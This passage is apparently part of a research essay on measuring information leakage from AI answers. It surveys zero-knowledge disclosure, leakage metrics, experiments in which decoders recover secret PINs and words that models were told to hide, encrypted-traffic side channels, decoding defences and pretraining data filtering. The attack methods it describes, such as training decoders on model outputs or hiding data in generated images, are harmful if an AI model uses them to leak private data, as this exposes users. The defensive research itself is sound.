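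Google used the method after finding two quantum circuits, or sequences of operations for a quantum computer, that could break the cryptography behind most cryptocurrencies. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) estimates that a future machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, could run the circuits in minutes. That is about one twentieth of the number of qubits in earlier estimates. Google kept the circuits secret but published a zero-knowledge proof of their size, partly because unsupported claims can damage confidence in a currency.

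A reader who can't see the evidence has to trust the program that checks it. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security company exploited bugs in Google's program to forge a better result. The program tested a secret circuit on 9,024 random inputs and counted its operations. Trail of Bits wrote a circuit with about six million operations of the most resource-intensive kind and obtained a valid proof that it had none. Google has fixed the bugs, which don't affect its scientific claims.

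According to *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026), other people had matched and improved on Google's circuits within two months. Bischoff, in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*, writes that the secrecy backfired. The published circuit sizes may have encouraged others to try by showing what was possible. Trail of Bits argues that such proofs don't replace full disclosure after people have had time to install a fix, because defenders need the technical details.

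### Commitments to undisclosed findings

A finder can also publish a commitment without any proof. Anthropic does this for software vulnerabilities that its models discover. It runs the details of each one through SHA-3-512, a hash function that turns a text of any length into 512 bits, and publishes the result. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. When Anthropic later releases the details, readers can hash them and check that the result matches the published hash.

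On November 2, 2026, the list had 7,349 entries. Until Anthropic reports a finding to the software's maintainers, its entry shows only the hash and a date. The program's name and the type of flaw appear when the disclosure period ends. Immediate publication would be risky because Anthropic knew of patches for only 629 (about 12%) of the 5,087 vulnerabilities it had reported.

A hash does not hide details that a reader can guess. If there are 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) plausible descriptions of a flaw, an attacker can hash all of them and look for a match. Adding 128 random bits to the text before hashing would make this search impractical, although an attacker with unlimited computing power could still try every combination.

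A commitment also doesn't show that a finding is real, because the hash of a false report looks as random as the hash of a true one. Readers have to take the dates partly on trust too, since they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the date it published the hash.

*Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (2024) compares commitments with zero-knowledge proofs for a competition in which the organiser plants a fake bug. A commitment lets the organiser show afterwards that the bug was there from the start, while a zero-knowledge proof can convince participants before they begin, without revealing where the bug is.

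### Which answers can be given this way?

Zero-knowledge proofs suit answers in which the useful fact W is that a claim is true and the dangerous fact S is the evidence for it, provided a computer can check that evidence in a reasonable time. Cuéllar and colleagues note that such proofs exist for all problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

*some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that Anthropic's attack on the signature scheme HAWK is easy to check because it recovers keys and signs chosen messages within hours. The finder could convince a sceptic without a zero-knowledge proof by signing a message the sceptic chooses. Anthropic also found a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. This attack is harder to check because it is a small speed-up of an attack that takes too long to run. A computer-checked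 mathematical proof can help, but an expert still has to confirm that the theorem describes the attack correctly.

Claims about chemistry and biology usually depend on experiments. A zero-knowledge proof could show that a secret laboratory file contains certain measurements, but not that anyone measured correctly.

Many people who ask an AI system a question want an explanation. A proof that some list of hurtful remarks exists would not help the woman with the difficult coworker, because she needs the list. A doctor treating a poisoned patient may need to know how the poison works, and a proof that somebody else knows would not help. Here the useful fact is part of the evidence, so a zero-knowledge proof hides it from the honest reader as well as the misuser.

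## Does a small leak in bits mean a small harm?

Many of the guarantees described so far limit I(S;A), the average leakage in bits. A company wants to limit harm, which depends on what a misuser can do with those bits. In *Quantitative Information Flow and Side Channels*, Bultan (2021) works through a comparison published by Geoffrey Smith in 2009, in which the number of bits leaked is a poor guide to the harm.

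Let S be a number made of 64 random bits. One program prints all of S if S is divisible by 8, which happens one time in eight, and otherwise prints 1. Another program always prints the last nine bits of S. Both programs follow fixed rules, so each one's leakage is the entropy of its output. For the all-or-nothing program this is

I(S;A) = ⅞ · log₂(8/7) + ⅛ · 64 ≈ 8.17 bits,

because it prints 1 with probability 7/8 and each multiple of 8 with probability 2⁻⁶⁴. The nine-bit program leaks 9 bits, so it seems slightly worse.

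Suppose S opens a safe, and a thief who has seen the output may try one number. With the all-or-nothing program, he succeeds at least one time in eight. With the nine-bit program, he still lacks 55 bits, so his chance is 2⁻⁵⁵, or about 1 in 36 quadrillion.

The all-or-nothing program leaves the thief with no uncertainty one time in eight and almost 64 bits of it the rest of the time. His uncertainty therefore averages 55.8 bits, but his chance of success is at least one in eight. Gaboardi and Stoughton, in *Quantitative Information Flow*, warn against inferring the chance of success from the average, which here would give about 2⁻⁵⁵·⁸.

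Mutual information is a better guide to harm when it is close to zero. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, implies that a leakage of ε bits raises the chance that any given misuse succeeds by at most 0.59·√ε. That limit is 0.06 percentage points for a millionth of a bit, almost 6 points for a hundredth of a bit, and 59 points for a whole bit. At 8 bits, the inequality gives no protection. Strong secrecy on a wiretap channel makes the leakage approach zero, but an editor who releases useful facts about a dangerous subject will often leak far more than a hundredth of a bit.

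### The chance of a correct first guess

Smith proposed measuring the thief's chance directly. Before he sees any output, his best guess is right with probability

V(S) = max p(s).

Afterwards, it is right with an average probability of

V(S|A) = Σ p(a) · max p(s|a).

The min-entropy leakage is log₂[V(S|A)/V(S)], the logarithm of the factor by which the thief's chance has grown. It is about 61 bits for the all-or-nothing program and 9 bits for the nine-bit program, which correctly ranks the all-or-nothing program as more harmful when the thief has one attempt.

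Gaboardi and Stoughton compare the all-or-nothing program with one that always prints everything except the last three bits. The second program leaves eight candidates, so its min-entropy leakage is also 61 bits. With eight attempts, a thief who lacks only three bits is certain to open the safe, but his chance with the all-or-nothing program is still about one in eight. If a wrong number sets off an alarm, he would prefer the all-or-nothing program, because he can tell from its output whether he has the right number.

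Min-entropy leakage can also be zero when an output is revealing. In *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues describe a cancer test that is positive for 90% of people with cancer and 7% of people without it. If one person in 125 has cancer, a positive result raises the probability of cancer from 0.8% to about 9.4%. "No cancer" remains the best guess whatever the result, so the test doesn't improve the chance of guessing correctly, but an insurer deciding whom to reject would still want to see the results.

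### When nobody knows what the misuser wants

Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, assume that the designer of a system doesn't know what the attacker is trying to find out. He may want S itself or any other quantity U that is connected to the answer only through S. Maximal leakage is the largest value, over all such U, of

log₂[V(U|A)/V(U)].

There are infinitely many possible U, but Issa and colleagues proved that the maximum has a simple formula:

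maximal leakage = log₂ Σ max p(a|s).

Maximal leakage is the base-2 logarithm of a sum over the possible answers. Each answer a contributes the highest probability with which any possible secret s leads to it. For the cancer test, the sum is 0.90 + 0.93 = 1.83, so the maximal leakage is 0.87 bits. The mutual information is only about 0.02 bits.

The proof constructs a U for which the attacker's chance grows by this factor. In the cancer example, we can divide the people without cancer into 124 equally large groups by something unrelated to the test, such as the last digits of a phone number. Together with the people who have cancer, this makes 125 equally likely cases, so without the test result an attacker guesses the right case one time in 125. With the result, the attacker should guess "cancer" if it is positive and any one of the other groups if it is negative. The overall chance of being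 right is then (0.90 + 0.93)/125, which is 1.83 times as high.

If the maximal leakage is ℓ bits, seeing the answer A multiplies an attacker's chance of guessing any such U by at most 2^ℓ. Issa and colleagues show that the formula stays the same if the attacker can guess several times, needs only an approximately correct guess, or decides what to look for after reading A. The formula depends on which values of S were possible beforehand, but not on how likely each one was. Maximal leakage is never less than mutual information and can be any number of times larger.

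Maximal leakage also detects leaks that average error, the secrecy measure in Yamamoto's work on source coding, can miss. Issa and colleagues take an example from Schieler and Cuff in which the sender tosses a coin and releases either a secret string of bits or the same string with every bit flipped. Each bit is wrong half the time, which is as bad as random guessing, yet an attacker can recover the whole string in at most two attempts. For a 64-bit string, the maximal leakage is 63 bits.

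Maximal leakage has the disadvantage of counting harmless information too. If a fixed rule determines the answer from S, the maximal leakage is the logarithm of the number of possible answers, even if those answers differ only in details that nobody could use for harm.

### What is a guess worth?

A company that knows something about misusers' aims can be more specific. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, introduced a gain function g(w,s), which gives the value to the attacker of taking action w when the secret is s. Before he sees the answer, his best action has an expected value of

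V_g(S) = max Σ p(s) · g(w,s), with the maximum over all actions w.

V_g(S|A) is the average value of his best action after he sees the answer. The leakage under g is log₂[V_g(S|A)/V_g(S)]. If g is 1 for an exact guess and 0 otherwise, the leakage is the min-entropy leakage. Other gain functions reward a guess that is nearly right, a guess about part of the secret, or a list of guesses that includes the right one.

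Penalties for wrong guesses let us model the safe with the alarm. Suppose opening the safe is worth 1 to the thief, setting off the alarm is worth -1, and walking away is worth 0. The all-or-nothing program is worth 1/8 to him, since he walks away whenever it prints 1. The program that hides three bits is worth nothing to him, because an attempt would succeed one time in eight and fail the other seven, for an average loss of 3/4, so he always walks away.

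Maximal leakage is an upper limit on the leakage for any gain function that is never negative, whatever the attacker believed beforehand. If the gain function can take negative values, the ratio V_g(S|A)/V_g(S) may be meaningless, and one has to use the difference V_g(S|A) − V_g(S) instead.

The difference between an attacker's chances of success before and after a leak can also be more informative than their ratio when both measures make sense. Alvim and colleagues imagine a system with 1,000 users, each with a random 10-bit password, that reveals the password of one randomly chosen user. The attacker's chance of guessing all the passwords rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰, a factor of 2¹⁰. If he only wants to get into anybody's account, his chance rises from 2⁻¹⁰ to 1, also a factor of 2¹⁰. The leakage is 10 bits in both cases, but the first increase is negligible, while the second makes him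 certain to get into an account.

Leaking a few bits of dangerous instructions can help one person far more than another. Suppose each step of a process has 16 equally likely options, and an answer reveals one step. Anyone who lacked that step learns 4 bits, which multiplies their chance of guessing every missing step correctly by 16. That chance rises from 1/16 to 1 for someone who lacked only that step, but from 2⁻⁴⁰ to 2⁻³⁶ for someone who lacked ten.

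Semantic secrecy also limits the difference between an attacker's chances of success with and without the released answer. Issa and colleagues prefer ratios for secrets that are already hard to guess, such as passwords, but they show that with a maximal leakage of ℓ bits, this difference is at most 1 − 2^(−ℓ). That is about 0.7 percentage points for a hundredth of a bit and 50 for one bit.

### One missing step

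In a small example that combines all the measures, a misuser knows every step of a harmful process except one, which has 16 equally likely options. He also doesn't know a harmless detail, such as which of 16 equally likely laboratories developed the process. The step and the detail together make up S, which has 8 bits. Without an answer from the AI, his first attempt has a 1 in 16 (6%) chance of success, and he needs 8.5 attempts on average.

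Compare four answers, each with a mutual information of 4 bits:

- "Step" names the missing step.
- "Detail" names the laboratory.
- "All or nothing" names both half the time, at random, and is otherwise silent.
- "Shortlist" narrows the step to two options and the laboratory to eight.

The gain function in the table is 1 if he picks the right step and 0 otherwise. The last column gives the average impermissible information leakage, the measure Glukhov and colleagues use for language models. Here, the forbidden question is what the missing step is.

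| Answer | Mutual information (bits) | Min-entropy leakage (bits) | Maximal leakage (bits) | First attempt succeeds | Leakage under the gain function (bits) | Average attempts needed | Impermissible leakage (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 4 | 4 | 4 | 100% | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Detail | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6% | 0 | 8.5 | 0 |
| All or nothing | 4 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 53% | 3.1 | 4.75 | 2 |
| Shortlist | 4 | 4 | 4 | 50% | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

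Mutual information does not distinguish an answer that guarantees the misuser's success from one that is useless to them. Min-entropy leakage and maximal leakage are equal here because all 256 combinations of step and laboratory are equally likely. Both rank "All or nothing" as the worst answer because it can reveal the laboratory as well as the step, but "Step" is more dangerous.

"All or nothing" and "Shortlist" are about equally useful to someone who can try once with no penalty for failure. If a failure would hurt him as much as a success would help him, "All or nothing" is worth 0.5 to him and "Shortlist" is worth nothing. If he can try twice with no penalty, "Shortlist" guarantees success, while "All or nothing" gives him a 56% chance. A company can't say which answer is safer until it decides which of these misusers it is worried about.

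### Time saved by ruling things out

Glukhov and colleagues' measure counts only forbidden conclusions, so the harmless detail doesn't affect it. A positive cancer result would count if "cancer" were the forbidden conclusion. The measure also reflects changes in a misuser's confidence that leave his best guess unchanged, which is why they preferred it to comparing his accuracy before and after the exchange.

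Because the measure multiplies the gain by the misuser's final confidence, it gives little weight to an answer that rules out many wrong options but leaves many others. Suppose a misuser has 1,024 equally likely options for a missing step, and each takes a week to test. He expects to need 512.5 weeks, almost ten years. An answer that narrows the options to 32 reduces this to 16.5 weeks, or about four months. His confidence in the right option is still only 1/32, so the impermissible leakage is

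(1/32) · log₂ 32 ≈ 0.16 bits.

By comparison, an answer that reduces two options to one leaks 1 bit and saves him half a week on average. By this measure, it is more than six times as bad as the answer that saves more than nine years. The logarithm without the weighting would give 5 bits to the answer that saves years and 1 bit to this one, which is closer to what matters to someone who can keep trying. Neither version accounts for what the forbidden knowledge is for, so a bit counts the same whether it helps with a prank or a pandemic.

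In *Maximal Guesswork Leakage*, Kurri, Managoli and Prabhakaran (2024) measure the time saved as the factor by which the expected number of guesses falls. Like Issa and colleagues, they take the worst case over everything an attacker might want to find out. They prove that if a single answer rules out even one possible value of S with certainty, this factor has no limit.

A leak of only a few bits can save a misuser many tests, because one possibility can take much longer to test than another. Suppose he thinks that two methods are equally likely to work. One has a single version, and the other has 1,000 equally likely versions. He would try the single version first, then the others, and would need about 251 tests on average. If an answer tells him that the method with 1,000 versions doesn't work, he needs only one test, even though his chance of being right on the first attempt has only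 doubled, from 50% to 100%. With more versions, the same answer would save him even more tests.

The average number of guesses is misleading in other cases. For the thief with unlimited attempts, the all-or-nothing program reduces the average by only about 23%, because it includes all the days on which the program prints 1. The nine-bit program reduces the average by a factor of 512, but that still leaves about 2⁵⁴ guesses, more than anyone could enter by hand. Issa and colleagues object to the measure because it can make an obviously insecure system look secure.

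### What would a limit on harm have to specify?

A limit on leaked bits limits harm only under extra assumptions about how the two are related, as Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*. A company could instead try to limit harm itself. One way to adapt Alvim and colleagues' definitions to AI answers, which is an interpretation, would be to require

V_g(S|A) − V_g(S) ≤ δ

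for every kind of misuser the company is worried about.

The company would first have to describe what each of these people knows and could find out without the model, since V_g(S) is the harm that person could do anyway. If it estimates the probabilities from data, its calculation will be somewhat wrong. *On the Robustness of Information-Theoretic Privacy Measures and Mechanisms* (Diaz, Wang and colleagues, 2018) shows that for several measures, including the chance of a correct guess, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples. Halving the error takes about four times as much data. The company could instead protect against the worst possible beliefs, which would avoid estimating them. But Alvim and colleagues prove that deciding whether the difference can exceed a given limit for some set of beliefs is NP-complete, even if the misuser only wants to guess S,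 so no known method is efficient for every large problem.

The gain function has to describe what the misuser can do with the knowledge, including how many attempts he can make, what he loses if one fails, and whether he can tell when one has worked. It should also allow for the skill and equipment he needs, because knowing the right step doesn't mean he can carry it out. Uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with and without an AI model, can supply some of this information.

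A leaked detail that is harmless today may become dangerous when new information appears. Alvim and colleagues point out that someone's favourite dish may become sensitive information if medical researchers link diet to a disease. Similarly, the laboratory in the example would stop being a harmless detail if it later published the missing step. Maximal leakage allows for such discoveries, but it does so by counting every detail as if it were dangerous.

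The limit δ depends on the number of misusers as well as the size of the harm. If an answer raises the chance of success by one percentage point for each of 1,000 people who try, the expected number of successes rises by ten. That might be tolerable for a scam, but it would not be for a biological weapon.

The company would also have to decide which answers to count together. Maximal leakage adds up when the secrets and the answers about them are independent, so ten answers that each reveal one 4-bit step leak 40 bits. Differences in harm don't add up this way. For a person who lacks ten steps, any one of the ten answers raises the chance of success by about 1 in 73 billion. If the company tested each answer separately for such a person, it would approve all ten, and anyone who collected them would have the complete process.

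## How much do language model outputs reveal to an outside reader?

A personal assistant built on a language model may hold its user's PIN, calendar and medical notes in its context, the text it takes into account when it writes. Suppose the user asks for a short story and posts it online. The model is the sender, the user is the intended recipient, and a stranger who reads the post is the eavesdropper. This is the closest AI answers come to a real wiretap, because the recipient and the eavesdropper are different people and the recipient is allowed to know everything. Unlike in Wyner's model, the sender isn't trying to deliver the secret to anyone. The story has nothing to do with the PIN, so ideally I(S;A) = 0, where S is now the private fact and A is the released text.

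### Secret numbers

*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* tested eight commercial models by giving them a random number of one, two, four or eight digits and telling them to keep it private. The models refused all 160 direct requests for the number. The researchers then made harmless requests, such as for a list of random numbers. For each model and number length, they drew 1,000 secret numbers and collected ten responses per secret to each request. They trained small language models on most of the responses to decode the secrets, then tested them on a held-out tenth of the secrets.

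A two-digit secret has 100 possible values, or 6.64 bits of uncertainty. The decoders recovered every two-digit test secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Gemini, 0.54 bits of uncertainty remained, so its responses had leaked about 6.1 bits. Strong secrecy would require almost no leakage. For Opus, 2.06 bits remained even though the best guesses were always right, because this measure also depends on the decoder's confidence. It therefore tends to understate leakage. However, these results are for the best combination of request, decoder and number of responses for each model, and a reader who had to choose in advance might do worse.

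The decoders recovered 82% of four-digit secrets exactly from Opus and 44% from Gemini. For the 82% result, the reader chose each request based on the digits already recovered, so he had to be able to send requests to the assistant as well as read its outputs. With fixed requests, the figure for Opus was also 44%. Two models, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, showed no leakage overall at four digits or more, although the decoders could still recover the first digit of an eight-digit secret from Grok more than 30% of the time. For Gemini, the best decoder got 41% of the digits of eight-digit secrets right, compared with 10% by chance.

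In this test, requests for numbers of the same length as the secret leaked the most, and creative writing leaked almost nothing. Responses can reveal a secret even without digits. The researchers also put a one-digit secret in the context of 178 real user requests and deleted every digit from the responses. A decoder using the meaning of the remaining text still identified the secret 61% of the time for Opus. For GPT-5.4, the length of the response was enough to identify the secret 41% of the time.

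A further experiment used personal memories of the kind that assistants store, all belonging to one fictional user. A decoder read emails and other routine texts by Opus and decided whether a given memory had been in the context. It detected 64% of the memories that were there and raised a false alarm for 32% of those that weren't. In one case, it detected a note about two books on adoption from an email about productivity at work that didn't mention adoption. An ordinary judge, which looks for the memory in the text, found 8% of the memories with a false-alarm rate of 2.4%. At the same false-alarm rate, the decoder found 14%.

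### Giving a number away by avoiding it

The researchers propose that a model told to keep a number secret avoids writing it, even where it would turn up by chance. Suppose a model never writes its two-digit secret and picks evenly among the other 99 values. After ten lists of 20 numbers, a reader can rule out about 86 of the 100 values because they have appeared. After 25 lists, usually no more than one wrong candidate is left.

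This simple version can't explain the four-digit results. The reader saw only a few hundred numbers per secret, far too few to notice that one value in 10,000 was missing. For the reader to learn the first digit, the model must also have treated other numbers starting with that digit differently from the rest.

There is good evidence that the protection itself causes the leak. When the context contained several numbers of the same length, the decoders recovered the protected one and did no better than chance on the rest. Across the eight models, those that avoided their secret more also leaked more, with a rank correlation of 0.95, but most of that correlation comes from the gap between leaky and resistant models. Opus leaked more than GPT-5.4 even though it avoided its secret slightly less.

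For some models, the wording of the instruction affected how much they leaked. A decoder got 64% of Opus's digits right when the instruction was a long, formal confidentiality policy, and 5% when it was a single short sentence. Gemini leaked heavily under every wording. These comparisons used only ten test secrets per model, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

The researchers state that the attack depends on several assumptions. The reader must know which model wrote the text and how long the secret is, and must be able to query the same model beforehand to train a decoder. The instructions must also single out a specific value, because a general request for discretion doesn't tell the model what to avoid. Real PINs are less random than these secrets, which could make them easier or harder to recover. Training the decoder for the four-digit attack on Opus cost about $5,000 in queries,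 but the same decoder then works against every user of the model.

### Secret words in stories

In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. A second copy of the model then saw two stories written with different secrets and picked the one that matched a given word. For five of seven models, it was right 64% to 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, even though none of the stories contained the secret word. With "violin" as the secret, one model described finding an old stringed instrument and drawing a bow across it.

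Stronger instructions pushed the stories toward the opposite of the secret word. When told to avoid every theme associated with "patience", Opus wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives too fast. The guesser then usually picked the wrong story. For GPT-5.4, the guesser was right 42% of the time under the ordinary instruction and 9% under the stronger one, so a reader who knew to choose the opposite would be right 91% of the time. For a choice between two equally likely words, a guesser who is right with probability p has gained at least 1 − h(p) bits, where h is the binary entropy function. The stronger instruction therefore raised the information this guesser could detect from about 0.02 to 0.57 bits. However, guessers named the word outright in only 2 of 210 cases under the stronger instruction, compared with 45 of 210 under the ordinary one.

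The guesser couldn't identify the secret words from short jokes because the models kept repeating the same ones. Opus told one joke about atoms for 11 of its 15 secret words. An answer can't reveal more information than its own entropy, so a model that always gave the same answer would leak nothing. But the guesser's failure doesn't prove that the jokes were independent of the secrets. Opus told a different joke for the other four words, and a reader who had studied how Opus usually responds might have learned something from that.

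Larger models leaked more in this test. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no leakage, but the guesser was right 84% of the time for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. In the Gemma family, the guesser's accuracy rose from 59% at 4 billion parameters to 83–84% at 12 and 27 billion. Holtzman and West suggest that larger models attend more closely to their instructions and write more varied stories, which gives the secret more choices to influence.

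Even a small model can leak a secret to a reader who has a copy of the model. Such a reader can calculate how likely the model would have been to write a given text with each possible secret in its context. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters. They put a four-digit PIN in the model's context and had it write lists of random numbers. They then discarded every list that contained the PIN, a rearrangement of its digits or a number that differed from it in one digit. From about 20 of the remaining lists, they correctly identified 24 of 50 PINs from 10,000 candidates, and 36 were among their top five guesses. With lists of numbers from 1 to 10, which hardly varied, detection fell to chance.

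### What encrypted traffic reveals

An eavesdropper may learn something from an encrypted answer without being able to read it. Many services send an answer in small pieces as the model writes it, and encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of the pieces. This case fits the wiretap channel better than the earlier examples do, since the recipient's signal Y is the readable answer and the eavesdropper's signal Z is only a sequence of sizes and times.

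In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) recorded encrypted traffic from 28 models. They asked 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and up to 11,716 unrelated questions, then trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations. The best classifier scored at least 97% for 17 of the models, where 100% means perfect separation. The lowest score for any model was 71%.

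The researchers also projected that if only one conversation in about 10,000 were on the target topic, an eavesdropper could find 20% of those conversations with no false alarms for 17 models. They warn that this extrapolates from their tests, and the caution is justified. Even if none of the 11,716 unrelated questions had caused a false alarm, the true rate could still be about 1 in 3,900. At that rate, the eavesdropper would get roughly 13 false alarms for every target conversation he found.

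After the researchers reported the problem, OpenAI and Microsoft began adding random padding to the pieces. In a test on GPT-4o mini, padding lowered the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Sending several words at a time helped more for most models, but some services that already did so remained vulnerable. Sending pieces of equal size at a fixed rate would be much safer, but it would use more bandwidth and add delay. The total length of an answer could still reveal something unless the company hid that too.

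### What do the remedies guarantee?

The strongest remedy is to keep the secret out of the model's context. If none of the model's input depends on S, the data processing inequality gives I(S;A) = 0 for any reader and any number of answers. Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend separating passwords and sensitive records from the contexts in which models write text for outsiders. For example, a separate program could enter a password without adding it to the model's context. Separation doesn't work when the task requires the private information, such as summarising a medical record.

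Deleting the secret from a document may also leave clues. In *DP-Fusion* (Thareja, Nakov and colleagues, 2025), a model paraphrased court cases, and an attacker then tried to pick the right name, code or date from five options. The attacker was right 63% of the time when the model saw the whole document and was told to protect privacy. When the private details were removed beforehand, this fell to 28%, slightly above the 20% expected by chance.

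Instructions can reduce leaks, but their effects vary and they don't guarantee secrecy. Telling models not to reveal their secret word reduced leakage in stories for most models tested, but made no difference for Opus. Warning Qwen3-8B that someone would check its lists for leaks cut single-list detection from 79% to 44%, still above the 20% expected by chance. Giving Llama 4 a decoy word to focus on reduced detection of its real secret to chance, but the guesser could then detect the decoy.

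An output filter that searches for a secret stops a model from stating it openly, but can't detect the traces described above. The filter can even add to those traces, because if it blocks every list that contains the PIN, the PIN becomes the only number that never appears.

### Rules that limit the influence of a secret

Another approach changes how the system selects words. *DOMBA* (Segal, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025) is designed for a company that trains a model on documents from departments with different access rights. It divides the departments into two groups and trains a separate model on each, so that a secret from one group appears in only one model's training data. The system then favours a word only if both models give it a high probability.

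Models choose from a vocabulary of words and parts of words. For a possible next word t, let r₁(t) be the probability that the first model gives it, divided by the geometric mean of that model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Let r₂(t) be the same for the second model. DOMBA takes the smaller of the two and rescales the results into probabilities. The combined system's relative probability is then

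r(t) = √D · min{r₁(t), r₂(t)},

where D is the geometric mean, over the vocabulary, of the larger of r₁/r₂ and r₂/r₁. The factor √D comes from the rescaling. It is close to 1 when the models agree about most words. Suppose they agree about everything except a secret project name, which one model considers a thousand times likelier than the other does. In a vocabulary of 40,000 words, √D is then about 1.0002, so the combined system gives the name almost exactly the relative probability that the uninformed model gives it. Segal and colleagues prove that no other way of combining the models has a better worst-case limit.

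In the tests, the largest such factor was 4.69, compared with more than ten billion for a simple average of the two models' probabilities. But the limit applies to each word separately and the factors multiply, so a factor of 4.69 per word would come to about five million over ten words. The guarantee also fails if both groups of documents contain the secret. The tests used film reviews, recipes and a 2018 model with 117 million parameters, so they show little about how well the method works with current models.

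DOMBA covers secrets from training. For secrets in the context, Thareja and colleagues run the same model with and without the marked private passages, then mix the two sets of probabilities so that the result stays close to the version without them. In their court-case test, the attacker was right 26% to 29% of the time, about the same as with simple deletion, and the text was only slightly closer to the original than with deletion. The formal guarantee is far weaker than these results, because even its strictest setting would allow the probability of an output to change by a factor of nearly nine million. *DP-MIND* (2026) states that existing methods of this kind do not systematically address contexts of a million tokens (words or parts of words).

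A limit on the whole answer is easier to connect with leakage. He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, designed one to stop models from reproducing copyrighted books. It compares a capable model with a safe one trained only on openly licensed text, and requires

average of log₂[p(A)/p_safe(A)] ≤ K,

where p and p_safe are the probabilities that the combined system and the safe model give to the answer. If only the capable model has access to a secret S, this also ensures that I(S;A) ≤ K bits.

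Because K limits an average, it allows rare but complete disclosures. Suppose the safe model would produce a certain passage with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. With K = 10 bits, the combined system may still produce it up to about 11% of the time. The limit also applies to each answer separately, so a reader with ten answers could learn up to 10K bits.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a system for combining several models without knowing which ones are safe. The system draws a candidate answer and is more likely to release it if enough of the models give it similar probabilities. If it accepts none of R candidates, it gives no answer. The untrusted models can therefore leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits per answer, or 2 bits when R = 3. In a test with three image sources, one of which hid a credit card number in its pictures, the system released none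 of the altered pictures across 30 prompts, but that source was unusually easy to exclude. Independently trained language models rarely agree on the probability of a long answer, so with text the system might often give no answer.

These rules don't distinguish useful private information from harmful private information. They suppress any answer that depends on information only one model has, whether or not the reader should get that answer.

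### Why a PIN is not like dangerous knowledge

The measurements above depend on conditions that dangerous knowledge doesn't meet. A researcher can change the PIN given to a model, keep everything else the same, and compare the outputs. Nobody can do this with a fact about chemistry, which has only one true value and is spread through what the model learned in training. The values of a random PIN also have known probabilities, which dangerous facts lack.

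The decoders in *Inadvertent Context Leakage* also had to learn from examples labelled with the correct secret. An attacker can easily make such examples for PINs by inventing the PINs and putting them into his own prompts. But to label examples with the correct steps of a dangerous process, he would already have to know the steps.

A four-digit PIN has about 13 bits, and a reader who learns them can use the PIN at once. Instructions for a laboratory procedure may contain thousands of bits, so a few bits hidden in an unrelated story would rarely be much help to a misuser who lacks the rest. But he doesn't need hidden traces if he can ask about the procedure and read the reply. Glukhov and colleagues' experiment with questions about weapons of mass destruction is closer to his situation, because it measured what a reader could infer from the plain meaning of the answers.

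## What does the theory imply for filtering dual-use answers?

The surest way to stop a model from revealing a PIN is to keep the PIN out of its context. A company can try the same with dangerous knowledge by keeping it out of the training data. Let θ be the trained model, together with anything it can look up, and let Q be the user's question. The model produces its answer A from θ and Q, so the data processing inequality gives

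I(S;A|Q) ≤ I(S;θ|Q).

However the user words the question, the answer can't contain more information about the dangerous fact S than the model's parameters θ do, so a model that lacks this knowledge needs no filter for it. Refusals and output filters leave the knowledge in θ and control its release, but a filter that runs much faster than the model cannot work for every model.

### Taking the knowledge out

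Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried this at Anthropic in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They used a classifier to score training documents for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They then removed every document that scored above a threshold and trained a medium-sized model from scratch on the rest. It answered 30.8% of the WMDP benchmark's multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 33.7% for a model trained on unfiltered data. Guessing gives 25%, so filtering removed a third of the advantage over chance (2.9 of 8.7 percentage points). Tests of general knowledge, code and prose showed no significant loss.

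The cut is larger in bits. If a model picks the right one of four options with probability p, and its errors fall evenly on the other three, its choice carries

2 − h(p) − (1 − p) log₂ 3

bits about the right answer. That is 0.027 bits at 33.7% and 0.012 bits at 30.8%, so the information fell by more than half. But even the unfiltered model could hardly answer these questions, and the experiment therefore says little about models that can.

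A classifier based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on artificial test documents, but when Chen and colleagues added it as a second step, the trained model became slightly better at answering the dangerous questions. They suspect this happened because real documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports a stronger effect. The researchers removed documents about biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters, using a list of about 6,000 terms and a small classifier. Their best filters brought accuracy on WMDP's biology questions close to chance, with little loss elsewhere. The University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks* reports that the filters removed 8–9% of the data. After further training on 300 million tokens of papers about biological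 threats, the filtered models scored higher than before but still below the unfiltered model. Filtering the training data matters most for models that anyone can download, since their users can switch off any filter on the answers.

Filtering worked much less well when the question supplied the missing knowledge. Given the abstract of a relevant paper, the filtered models answered questions about it almost as well as the unfiltered one. In the inequality, the abstract is part of Q, so the user already had the information, although the model may help the user understand it. If the model can find the abstract by searching the web, the abstract belongs to θ and the filtering has achieved little. EleutherAI suggests that a company could make use of this by giving access to a database of dual-use knowledge only in trusted users' sessions.

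### Unlearning, or marking what is dangerous

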